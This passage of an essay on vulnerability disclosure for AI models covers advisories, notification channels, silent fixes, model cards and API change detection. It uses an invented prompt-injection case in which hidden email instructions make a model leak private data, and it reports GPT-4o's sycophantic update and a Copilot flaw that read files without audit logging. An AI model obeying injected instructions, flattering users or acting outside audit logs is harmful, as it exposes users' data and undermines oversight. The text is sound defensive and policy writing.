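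The first fixed version can also become a poor recommendation. In September, CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) described another Transformers flaw, which affects versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1. Anyone who had upgraded only to 5.3.0 was exposed again. CSAF has separate entries for the first fixed version and the recommended version, so a vendor can update its recommendation without changing the record of which version first fixed the flaw. Model developers will need the same separation, because a newer model that resists one injection may be vulnerable to another.

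Sometimes there is no fixed version to recommend. In October 2026, AWS announced two critical flaws in Multi Model Server, its software for serving machine-learning models. thenote.app reports that a malicious model archive could write files outside its intended folder, possibly letting an attacker run code, and that an attacker could make the management interface send requests to unintended destinations. The flaws affect every published version. The software has reached end of life, and AWS archived the code in November 2025, so a fix looks very unlikely.

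"No fix planned" is the right CSAF category for this, but customers still need to know what they can do. They could move to other serving software and, until then, load only archives they have built themselves and block outside access to the management interface. A developer that no longer maintains an old set of weights should likewise tell people that no corrected version is coming, name a replacement and list restrictions for anyone who can't switch yet.

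Anthropic's advisories for Claude Code, published on the tool's GitHub page, are easier to act on. According to Expel, users should update to version 1.0.111 to fix a command-execution flaw and to 2.0.65 to fix a flaw that leaks data. But these flaws are in the tool, not the model, and a customer's scanner may not flag even these. Expel checked whether three scanner companies had published identifiers for Claude Code's three highest-ranked flaws, and found them for four of the nine combinations of company and flaw (44%). Coverage may be somewhat better, because for one of the companies Expel looked at only one group of checks.

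For flaws that will last for months, a developer can keep a page of known issues, as Google does for its coding tool Antigravity. The page helps companies decide whether to adopt a product, but existing customers have little reason to reread it, so the developer also needs to notify them when it adds a serious flaw.

### Channels

| Channel | Whom it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a security contact | API customers with a current address | The contact has left, or takes the email for a scam |
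| Console banner | People who log in to the developer's console | A product can run for months without anyone logging in, and platform customers use another console |
| Changelog | Engineers planning an upgrade | Readers overlook a security fix among new features |
| Status page | Staff checking for an outage | A vulnerable model still works, so nobody looks |
| Advisory feed | Security teams that subscribe, and their tools | Many customers never subscribe, and product names may not match |
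| Model hub page | People about to download the model | People who already have the weights don't return |

The developer should publish the full advisory at one permanent URL and link to it from the other channels. Email is the best way to reach API customers because they don't have to look for the advisory. The hub page and feed matter more for reaching publishers of derivative models, since the developer may not have their email addresses.

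A public page isn't enough. *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about*, from the security newsletter Patch Day Alert, argues that AWS's customers have probably never subscribed to the company's bulletins page. It also says that the US government, which had a backlog of about 27,000 CVE records at the end of 2025, has narrowed the range of records it adds details to. A customer's tools may therefore find a CVE number but not the data they need to match it to a product.

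Labels can also stop being useful. AWS marked its SageMaker notice, *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), "Important (requires attention)", but put the same label on the Athena notice, which asked customers to do nothing. An email subject such as "Action needed: restrict email access in Example-4" is clearer.

Customers also need a way to check that a notice is real. An attacker could send a convincing emergency email with a link to "corrected" weights that contain a trojan. The developer should sign its emails, repeat the notice on its own site and publish the hash of any corrected file.

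Developers already know how to write clear notices when they retire a model, such as OpenAI's six-month warnings. The retirement date gets customers' attention because any product that still calls the model after that date will stop working. Nothing visible happens to a customer who ignores a vulnerability notice, so the notice has to explain the danger. Developers also can't wait six months to send it, and they should include former customers.

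### An advisory for the running example

In this version, the invented developer is called Example AI and its model Example-4. The advisory goes out publicly on 15 March, when the embargo ends.

> **Example-4: hidden instructions in emails can expose private data** (Advisory EX-003, revision 1, 15 March)  
> **Who should read this:** This advisory is for anyone whose product uses Example-4 to read emails, documents or web pages from outsiders.  
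> **Affected:** The vulnerability affects version example-4-0115, released on 15 January, whether used through the API, a cloud platform or downloaded weights. The CSAF copy of this advisory lists the file hashes.  
> **Risk:** The model may follow instructions hidden in material it reads. If it can also send messages or open links, an attacker could obtain private data.  
> **Success rate:** Example AI tested an email assistant on default settings with 20 wordings of the attack. Without a filter, 60 of 500 attempts succeeded (12%; 95% confidence interval 9% to 15%). With the filter added to the API on 8 March, 10 of 500 succeeded (2%; 1% to 4%).  
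> **Not yet protected:** The filter doesn't cover cloud platforms or downloaded weights. Platforms expect a corrected model on 29 March. Example AI will give a date for corrected weights in its next update.  
> **Recommended action:** For cloud platforms and downloaded weights, Example AI recommends either stopping the model from reading outside material or removing its ability to send messages and open links. For the API, it recommends requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.  
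> **Logs:** Example AI recommends searching logs from 15 January for messages or link requests that no user asked for, especially just after the model read something from outside. Any data involved should be treated as exposed.  
> **Derivatives:** Example AI made 24 attempts on each of 62 derivatives. At least one succeeded on 19 of 20 quantized models, 17 of 30 fine-tuned models and 6 of 12 merged models. The others may still be vulnerable at a lower rate. Publishers can ask Example AI to test their models.  
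> **Known attacks:** Example AI knows of no attacks on the API. It can't see activity on cloud platforms or private copies.  
> **Withheld:** Example AI is withholding the attack text because attacks still succeed. It will reconsider once corrected weights are available.  
> **Contact:** Questions can be sent to Example AI's security team, quoting EX-003. The next update is due on 29 March.

The advice differs by route because the risks are different. The log search describes the signs of a successful attack and leaves out the text that causes it, so a bank can investigate without learning how to carry out the attack. Offering to test derivatives also means the developer doesn't have to send the attack text to 1,800 publishers. When Example AI updates the advisory on 29 March, it should summarise the change in the revision history so that customers can quickly see whether they need to do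 anything else.

### Two common failures

Some notices contain nothing to act on:

> We have strengthened Example-4's defences against prompt injection as part of our ongoing work on safety. Customers will benefit automatically.

A bank on a cloud platform would conclude that it was protected, even though its assistant still followed 12% of hostile instructions. An API customer would have no reason to search its logs. The advisory would also fail the check in OASIS's *CSAF Document Checklist* (2022) for an action statement covering the affected products.

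Other notices give away the attack:

> An email containing the text below makes Example-4 forward the user's inbox. Customers should block this text. [The full attack text follows.]

Blocking one exact text does little good, because an attacker can reword it. Anyone can also copy the text and send it to assistants on the cloud platforms, which the filter doesn't cover.

Publishing an attack is easier to defend when a complete fix exists. Pluto Security included working code in its account of the Transformers flaw, but the fix, version 5.3.0, had been available for nearly three months. Pluto Security estimated that about 23% of weekly installs were still of vulnerable versions. Some of those users probably didn't have the kernels package, but the rest were exposed to an attack whose code was now public.

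## Fixing a flaw without announcing it

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often reduce a flaw's effects before any customer knows the flaw exists. If it never tells the people who were exposed, the change is a silent mitigation. In the running example, Example AI could have added its filter on 8 March and never published an advisory. Its API customers would still have been safer on 9 March than on 7 March, so even a careful developer might see little reason to notify them.

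### What a developer can change alone

The quickest change is often to add a classifier that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the customer. Example AI's filter is an input classifier that checks emails for hidden instructions. Customers notice a classifier only when it blocks something. It will sometimes block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did with ordinary coding work.

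A developer can also add system instructions, text that the model reads before the customer's own prompt. For example, the developer could tell the model to treat the contents of an email as information and never as commands. This takes minutes and needs no retraining. But the model may ignore the instruction, and customers, who usually can't read it, may notice only that the assistant has become more cautious.

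Routing sends some requests to a different model. Example AI could pass any request containing an outside email to a model that resists injections better. Customers might notice a change in style or speed. The model name in the response would reveal the switch only if it identified the model that answered.

Finally, the developer can retrain the model and put the new version behind a general name such as "example-4". Customers who call that name get the new version with their next request. Customers who call the pinned version, example-4-0115, keep the vulnerable one, because pinning prevents the repair as well as unwanted changes.

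| Change | What a customer may notice | Effect on a pinned version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Refusals or cut-off answers, some of them mistaken | Same weights, but the classifier can still apply |
| System instructions | Different tone or more caution | Same weights, but behaviour can change |
| Routing | Different style, speed or mistakes | Some requests no longer reach the version the customer chose |
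| Replaced version | Different behaviour on many tasks | None, until the developer retires it |

Pinning a version therefore usually keeps the model's weights the same, but little else. A customer that tested example-4-0115 in February may get different results from it in April, even if Example AI has kept every promise it made about that version.

### The case for silence

If a fix on the server is complete and the service has no copies elsewhere, it protects everyone immediately and customers have nothing to do, which is one argument for not announcing it. In the running example, the filter covers only 40,000 of the 58,000 known recipients (69%), and protects them only partly. It raises the number of malicious emails an attacker needs for a better than even chance of success from six to 35. That is an improvement, but sending 35 emails is easy, and a bank could further reduce its risk by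 requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.

Secrecy may also keep attackers from learning about the flaw. This is a good reason to wait a few days before announcing it, while cloud platforms install their own protection, especially since attackers can sometimes turn a software patch into a working exploit within an hour. It is a weaker reason to stay silent permanently, because an advisory can leave out the attack text.

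Attackers are also more likely than customers to notice an unannounced fix. Someone already using the injection will soon see it fail more often, and after 24 failures in a row can be fairly sure that something has changed. The bank can't run the same test because it doesn't have the attack text.

Developers also worry that customers will ignore notices if they get too many, but they can reduce this risk without fixing every flaw silently. A company that adjusts its classifiers every week can put routine adjustments in a changelog and email customers only about flaws that require them to act or reassess their risk. The injection would qualify, since it could have exposed private data.

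### What customers lose

A fix doesn't undo earlier attacks. Example-4-0115 was available for 52 days before the filter was added, from 15 January to 8 March. If a bank's assistant read ten malicious emails in that time, the chance that at least one succeeded was 72%. The bank may have logs that show messages nobody asked for, but without a notice it has no reason to search them. If it deletes logs after 90 days, the earliest evidence will disappear in mid-April.

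Customers also waste time when a product changes for no apparent reason. Suppose Example AI's filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless emails. A bank whose assistant reads 20,000 emails a day would see about 100 failures daily. Its engineers would probably look first for a mistake in their own code. A sentence about the filter in a changelog could save them days, even if it didn't describe the injection.

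The 18,000 recipients on the other two routes lose the most, as do companies that run downloaded weights privately. The filter doesn't protect their copies, and if Example AI says nothing, they won't know to compensate by restricting what the model reads.

Silence is easiest to defend when the fix is complete, no copies exist outside the service, and the developer's logs show that nobody exploited the flaw. Even then, publishing a short notice takes little effort. AWS published one for a flaw in Athena that required no action from customers.

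### The Copilot audit log

In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the audit log that customers would need in order to check for past misuse. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's files, should add an entry to this log each time it uses a file. Security teams consult the log after a suspected leak.

*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, from the security company Pistachio, describes how its chief technology officer, Zack Korman, noticed on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without logging that it had opened the file. This happened when users asked Copilot for a summary without a link to the file, according to Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass*. An employee planning to steal documents could have used this to read them without leaving the usual log entry. Korman found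 the problem by accident, so others may have triggered it without meaning to.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in Copilot itself in August. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that he published his account after Microsoft said it wouldn't tell customers. By 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) had described the flaw and the fix to administrators. Most people who heard about the flaw presumably learned of it from Korman or the press.

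A year earlier, Microsoft's security response centre had introduced CVE records for flaws in its cloud services. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), it committed to issuing them for critical flaws even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft has kept to this in other cases. In May 2025, it published several cloud CVEs, including one for a Power Apps flaw that could disclose information. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes Microsoft's assurance that the flaws were fully mitigated and that users did not need to act.

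Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw "important", one level below critical on its scale, so on a literal reading it didn't break its promise. Its fix also reached every customer automatically, which is the usual argument for leaving a cloud flaw out of the CVE catalogue.

Korman's complaint is about the logs recorded before the fix. As Briefly quotes him, "your audit log is wrong, and Microsoft doesn't plan on telling you that". A company investigating a leak from July 2025 might clear an employee because the log showed no access to the stolen file. Customers couldn't repair Copilot, but if told about the flaw, they could have trusted the older logs less and looked for other evidence. The CVE Program's rules count "risk assessment" by others as a reason to disclose, and that reason seems to apply here.

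Microsoft's promise depends on a severity rating, which mostly measures how much damage an attacker could do. But a flaw rated below critical can easily require customers to recheck their records.

### Two public accounts of faults in hosted models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of a model that got worse without being attacked. In both cases, users noticed the problem before the company explained it.

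On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These are two of the methods in the table above, a quick partial fix followed by a slower complete one.

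OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May to explain what had gone wrong. New training signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because its evaluations and a trial with users looked good.

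OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, whether or not they seemed subtle, and to explain known limitations. This is sensible, because OpenAI had misjudged how subtle the change would be. But a promise to announce model updates wouldn't necessarily cover a new classifier.

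Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, covers faults in the systems that served Claude:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a change to the way the company spread requests across servers on 29 August, it reached 16% in the worst hour.
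- On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers made the model occasionally choose very unlikely words. A user who wrote in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- Also on 25 August, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that prepares the model's calculations for the chips. The bug sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some other models.

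Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, though some users had suspected it did. It was slow to find the causes, partly because its tests didn't pick up the problems users described and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations. The overlapping faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, so reports seemed to contradict one another.

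Reporting a fault like this as a percentage of requests can make it look smaller than it was. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages often went to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

The effects also differed by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud platform. Anthropic finished installing the routing fix on its own service and Google's by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. A single announcement that the fault was fixed on 16 September would have been wrong for Bedrock customers.

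Pinning a version wouldn't have protected anyone from these faults, because they lay in the routing, settings and code around the model. Anthropic's account at least gave customers dates, so a company that had Claude write reports in the last week of August could recheck them. But the account came two weeks after Anthropic had corrected the strange characters.

Both companies had less reason to keep quiet than a developer dealing with a prompt injection vulnerability would, because neither case involved a secret that attackers could exploit. But the cases show that a developer can explain a fault in a hosted model in considerable detail without giving customers anything to install.

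### Quiet fixes in shared software

Fixing a flaw silently causes different problems when other people distribute the code. A Linux distribution such as Debian usually keeps an older version of each program and copies important security fixes into it, so its maintainers need to know which changes are security fixes. If the program's developers don't label a security fix, it may look like routine cleanup.

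This may have happened with libheif, a library that opens images in formats many phones use. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the library's developers had changed the vulnerable code in 2025 without documenting the change as a security fix, and the flaw had no CVE. Debian's packages still contained the old code in July 2026. OpenAI's public help forum ran on Discourse, which used Debian's package to process uploaded images.

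On 25 July, researchers from the security company Hacktron used the flaw to take control of the forum. A separate weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system then gave them access to employees' ChatGPT accounts, and they used one account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that OpenAI confirmed a fix within about 14 hours. OpenAI said it had narrowed the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected ones. It paid Hacktron $6,500 for the sign-in weakness but noted that its bug-bounty rules excluded testing against the forum.

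The sources disagree about whether the libheif flaw was unannounced. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) follows Hacktron's account, but Cornelißen's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, published on 19 May 2026 and fixed in version 1.22.0. If that is right, Debian still hadn't shipped the fix two months after a public warning.

But Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes a flaw that lets an attacker read past the end of a block of memory, which could crash the program or leak data. Hacktron's flaw also let an attacker write outside a block of memory, which is much more useful for taking over a server. So the two may be different flaws in the same library. Hacktron says only that the missing label "might" explain Debian's delay.

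The case is still useful for thinking about released weights because publishers of derivative models, like Debian, start from someone else's work and decide which later changes to adopt. If Example AI uploaded corrected weights with the note "improved reliability", most publishers would have no reason to repeat their fine-tuning. Cornelißen's version also shows that even when a developer publishes a CVE record, it doesn't help users until someone delivers the fix to them.

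Later notices about libheif distinguished better between hosted and private copies. Discourse told its hosted customers that it had already protected them, and told everyone else to rebuild their installation, because updating through the web interface might leave the old library in place. Cornelißen reports that Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, disclosed a related flaw on 25 August. Vercel switched off the vulnerable feature on its own service and told people running Next.js themselves which versions to install. A model developer could likewise protect API customers itself and tell people who hold the weights which version to install.

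In April 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks told NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple that a malicious model file could run an attacker's code through their libraries NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok. The attack was possible because the libraries treated some of the file's descriptive data as instructions. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that all three companies had fixed the problem by the end of July. Palo Alto Networks published its account in January 2026.

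| Library | Fix | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Version 2.3.2, by end of July 2025 | CVE-2025-23304 |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | July 2025 | CVE-2026-22584 |
| FlexTok (Apple) | Code updated June 2025 | None named |

Salesforce rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, but the 2026 in the flaw's CVE number suggests that the public record came months after the fix. During those months, a user who saw the new version had little reason to install it quickly. FlexTok users may have had no notice other than the code change itself. Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks by December 2025, so the delay did no known harm, but the company could easily have missed an attack on a research group's private machine.

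Unlike a filter on a developer's server, these fixes helped only users who installed them. Once the new code was public, staying silent mostly kept users from knowing that they needed to update.

### Detecting changes from outside

Customers could rely less on announcements if they could detect changes themselves. In an early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

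The fall in the coding score looks worse than it was. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when the researchers submitted the answer unchanged. A programmer could have removed the marks in seconds, but a product that ran the code automatically might have broken. The comparison used two dated versions, so it shows what could happen to a customer who requested the model by its general name, not that OpenAI altered a pinned version.

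Later researchers tested whether an API was serving the model it claimed to serve. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then compare the two sets. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the API, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k scores how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best version of the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. The researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

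A difference in answers doesn't prove that a company secretly changed anything, since compressing a model or using different serving software can also affect its answers. The method is harder to use with a closed model because the customer has no trusted copy. The customer could instead save the model's answers on the day it approves the model and compare later answers with them.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on text output alone need many queries and can miss subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model. Log probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word, are more informative, but not every API provides them.

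When an API provides log probabilities, monitoring can be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly request one token (a word or part of a word) and test whether its average log probability has shifted. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method in their *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text output. It uses prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, because even a slight change to the model can alter which one it picks.

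A bank could run checks like these every hour and learn that its model had changed, but it wouldn't know whether the cause was a security fix, a new chip or a mistake. The checks could also miss Example AI's filter, which blocks emails that contain hidden instructions and doesn't change the model's weights. The bank's test prompts are harmless, so they would pass through the filter, and the results on 9 March would look the same as those on 7 March.

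## Keeping model cards and hub pages up to date

An advisory is for people who already use a model. Customers who arrive later are more likely to read the model card than to search for old advisories. The card's limitations section describes what the model does badly, so readers can decide whether to use it and what precautions to take. Frontier developers publish longer versions called system cards.

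Editing a card doesn't notify anyone. In the running example, Example AI released example-4-0115 on 15 January and published its advisory on 15 March. If it also describes the injection flaw on the card on 15 March, a company choosing a model the next day can read about it. A company that downloaded the weights during the previous 59 days relied on the old card and has no particular reason to look at it again. Example AI therefore needs both the advisory, as a dated record of one flaw, and the card, which should describe everything a new user currently needs to know about the model.

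### What cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 17% had a section on risks and limitations, according to a summary in *RiskRAG* (2025). The share was 39% among the 100 most downloaded models. The 2024 study also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives publishers a reason to write a card, but not necessarily one that lists weaknesses.

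These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and later counts disagree about how many models have a card at all. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face in 2025, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% had none. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Laufer's team counted cards as short as 11 characters. Their median card had about 238 words, making it shorter than the advisory for Example-4.

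Popular models have fuller cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 (75%) had fields specifically about safety. This is much higher than the other study's 39%, but the two studies used different samples and probably different tests. Much of Chae and colleagues' analysis relies on searching for safety-related keywords, which can't distinguish a useful warning from a passing mention.

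Chae and colleagues also complain that safety sections often contain only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". These sections omit what the developer tested, how the model failed and which attacks made it less safe. A bank can't use such a warning to choose between two models, because the warning applies equally to both.

Having more users doesn't seem to make developers write more about safety. The number of downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords a model's documentation contained. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the keywords, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively few.

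*Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 model cards for popular models. Seventeen included sample code, but only 12 covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishers are more likely to explain how to run a model than where it fails. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an earlier study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Readers therefore can't assume that a model lacks a flaw just because its card doesn't mention it.

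These studies cover models that people can download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also includes hosted models, and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

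The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed many of the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect companies' behaviour alone. The index also covers much besides safety warnings, such as training data and energy use. This may be why Meta's score halved even though its model cards contain so many safety keywords.

A few of the indicators matter for people who already use a model. Wan and colleagues checked whether each company publishes a change log, a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, and information about major security incidents. They also checked whether it offers or recommends protections against attacks to developers who build on the model. Judging by the published definitions, however, none of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a company tells deployers about flaws it discovers after release.

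### Whether developers revise cards after release

According to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), Hugging Face designed its dataset cards as "living documents" that people would revise, partly because academic papers can't be updated when a dataset changes.

Several researchers believe that revisions are rare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) claims in its introduction that new safety measures rarely lead developers to update their documentation, but does not measure this there. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that developers often neglect documentation when they update a model. It adds that even a revised card may lack the detail users need to anticipate how the new version will behave.

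The best data come from *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), which covers the histories of 380,000 models on Hugging Face, collected in November 2023, with more than 2.5 million commits (saved sets of changes). README files, which hold the model cards, were among the most frequently edited files, with 224,789 edits. But that is fewer than one edit per model, and the count seems to include the creation of the file, so it doesn't show that model cards are regularly revised.

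Castaño and colleagues then used a language model to classify the commits of 50,000 randomly chosen models. Of the commits made more than a week after the previous one, 40% changed documentation for users. Some publishers therefore do return to their cards after a quiet period, though the changes may be trivial. One commit the study gives as an example of a documentation change added a citation to the card for Databricks' Dolly model. In another example, Meta edited the README for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the commit list doesn't show whether any edit concerned a flaw. Two models are also too few to show what developers usually do.

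The researchers also excluded changes to README text from their classification, because including them would have made it more expensive and possibly less accurate. Their results therefore can't show how often or how quickly developers document newly discovered flaws in a model card.

Hugging Face keeps the earlier versions of each model card, so a researcher could fairly easily take flaws with a known publication date and check when, if ever, the affected model's card first mentioned them. It would also help to record whether the developer dated the change, since few readers will look through a file's history. The same check is harder for system cards published as PDFs, because a developer that replaces a PDF leaves readers with no easy way to see what changed unless it lists the changes.

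Even an up-to-date model card needs a way to identify the affected file. Publishers on Hugging Face can tag a model version with a label such as "v1.0", but Castaño and colleagues found tagged releases for only about 550 of the 380,000 models, or 0.14%. They also compared successive releases of 27 models and found that mostly the weights had changed, not the structure. Users therefore can't easily recognise a corrected model by inspecting its structure.

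Users may not be able to identify an affected model by its name. Ajibode and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* that a new version number on a language model often leaves it unclear what has improved. The model card should therefore give the hash of each affected file, or link to an advisory that does.

### What a hub can do

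A publisher can take other actions on a model hub besides editing the card, and the hub's operator can also act. The table shows whom each action is likely to reach.

| Action | People about to download | People who already have the weights | Publishers of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the card | Can read the warning first | Nothing, unless they return to the page | Nothing, unless they return; their own cards stay the same |
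| Pin a discussion | See it if they open the discussions | Nothing, unless they return or follow the page | Nothing, unless they return or follow the page |
| Flag a file as unsafe | See a warning beside the file | Nothing, unless their software checks for flags | Nothing, unless their software checks for flags |
| Mark a newer version | Can choose the newer one | Nothing, unless they return to the page | Nothing, unless they return to the page |
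| Restrict downloads | Have to request access | Automatic downloads may fail; saved copies still work | Same, and some adapters may stop loading |
| Remove the repository | Can't get the model or read its card | Automatic downloads fail; saved copies still work | Same, and some adapters may stop loading |
| Replace the weights | Get the corrected file | Automatic downloads may fetch it; saved copies stay the same | Have to repeat their fine-tuning |

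The first four actions inform people who visit the page. The last three can also affect people who don't visit it, but only by changing or breaking their product. An engineer whose assistant can't load its model will probably check the hub, so removing the repository works as a crude notice. But removal could also take a bank's assistant offline, and it doesn't alert anyone who saved a copy. A developer that has to withdraw dangerous weights should leave the card in place with an explanation.

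Replacing the weights, like updating a hosted model behind a general name, gives some users the new version without their knowledge and leaves others on the old one. The developer should publish the corrected weights under a new tag, mark them as the newer version, and keep the old card available for people still running the old file.

An "unsafe" flag is best for files that are dangerous to open, such as those containing malicious code, and for weights that someone has tampered with. It is less suitable for a prompt injection flaw, because the same weights may be safe enough in a product that never reads content from outside sources.

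Restricting downloads can give the publisher a contact list, but if the restriction starts after a flaw is discovered, it collects only the addresses of new downloaders. A developer that wants to send notices has to restrict downloads from release.

Publishers of derivatives are harder to reach through the parent model's page because they have their own pages. Chae and colleagues describe how safety information gets separated from a model as people modify and republish it. They suggest digital signatures for model cards and machine-readable records that the hub would pass from each model to its derivatives.

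Hugging Face could apply this idea to known flaws by using the parent tags that publishers already supply. A new entry on Example-4's card could then trigger a notice on the pages of all 3,000 declared derivatives, including those whose publishers Example AI can't contact. The notice should say that the derivative may have inherited the flaw, since fine-tuning can change the success rate. The notices would still miss undeclared derivatives and people who had already downloaded a derivative. Hugging Face could message those who were logged in when they downloaded the affected files, if it keeps those records.

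Chae and colleagues also suggest requiring people to acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it. This would make the warning harder to overlook, but many people would presumably click through without reading it, and nobody would see it when a scheduled script downloads the model.

### Extended model cards

Most cards have no obvious place for a flaw discovered after release. The extended model card proposed by Cattell and colleagues would provide one in its scope section, which lists known problems. Its intent section contains a mission statement and performance measures precise enough for a reader to test. One invented example, for a malware detector, gives a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for customers with more than 100 devices.

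The scope section separates problems the developer is working on from those it can't resolve in a reasonable time. The second group includes fundamental flaws that nobody can fix and flaws that may take several years to fix. For Example-4, the specific injection with a 12% success rate belongs in the first group because Example AI is preparing corrected weights, while the general risk that a language model will follow hidden instructions belongs in the second. Deployers need both entries because the corrected weights will address only the specific injection.

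Cattell and colleagues also distinguish the card for a model from the card for a whole system. In their example, a language model can produce hate speech but runs behind a filter that blocks it. The model's card should mention the hate speech, and the system's card should mention the filter. Similarly, Example AI should give the 12% rate on the page for its downloadable weights and the 2% rate in the documentation for its API. If it gave the 2% rate in both places, people running the weights would wrongly think they had a filter.

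The scope section is mainly meant to exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year, so a developer could use a broad entry such as "prompt injection is a known limitation" to reject every later report on the subject. A narrow entry with a measured rate prevents this. If Example AI's card lists a 12% success rate and a researcher finds a wording that works 40% of the time, the researcher has clearly found something new.

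The proposal would also make revisions depend less on the developer's goodwill. The outside panel that settles disputes could recommend changes to a card and check that the developer made them. Developers would review common uses of the model every three or six months. They would also keep the examples from each accepted report and retest them periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. The card for Example AI's next model could then include a result for the same injection.

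Cattell and colleagues planned to test their framework at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference by giving participants a model card and inviting them to report flaws that contradicted it. That test could show whether a card is precise enough for judging reports, but not whether deployers read revised cards or act on them.

### A limitations entry before and after

Before the advisory, the card on Example-4's hub page has the kind of general warning that Chae and colleagues criticise:

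> **Limitations:** Example-4 may produce inaccurate or harmful content and may be vulnerable to prompt injection. Users should apply appropriate safeguards.

On 15 March, Example AI keeps the general warning and adds an entry above it:

> **Known issue: hidden instructions in outside material** (added 15 March; next review 29 March)  
> **Affected:** Version example-4-0115 is affected, including every copy downloaded since 15 January. Advisory EX-003 [link] has the file hashes and further details.  
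> **Success rate:** In tests of an email assistant without a filter, 60 of 500 attempts succeeded (12%; 95% confidence interval 9% to 15%).  
> **Status:** Example AI is preparing corrected weights but has no release date yet. The filter on its API doesn't protect downloaded copies.  
> **Before using this model:** Deployers should either stop it from reading material from outsiders or remove its ability to send messages and open links.  
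> **Derivatives:** Many derivatives have the same flaw. Publishers should test theirs and add the result to their own cards.

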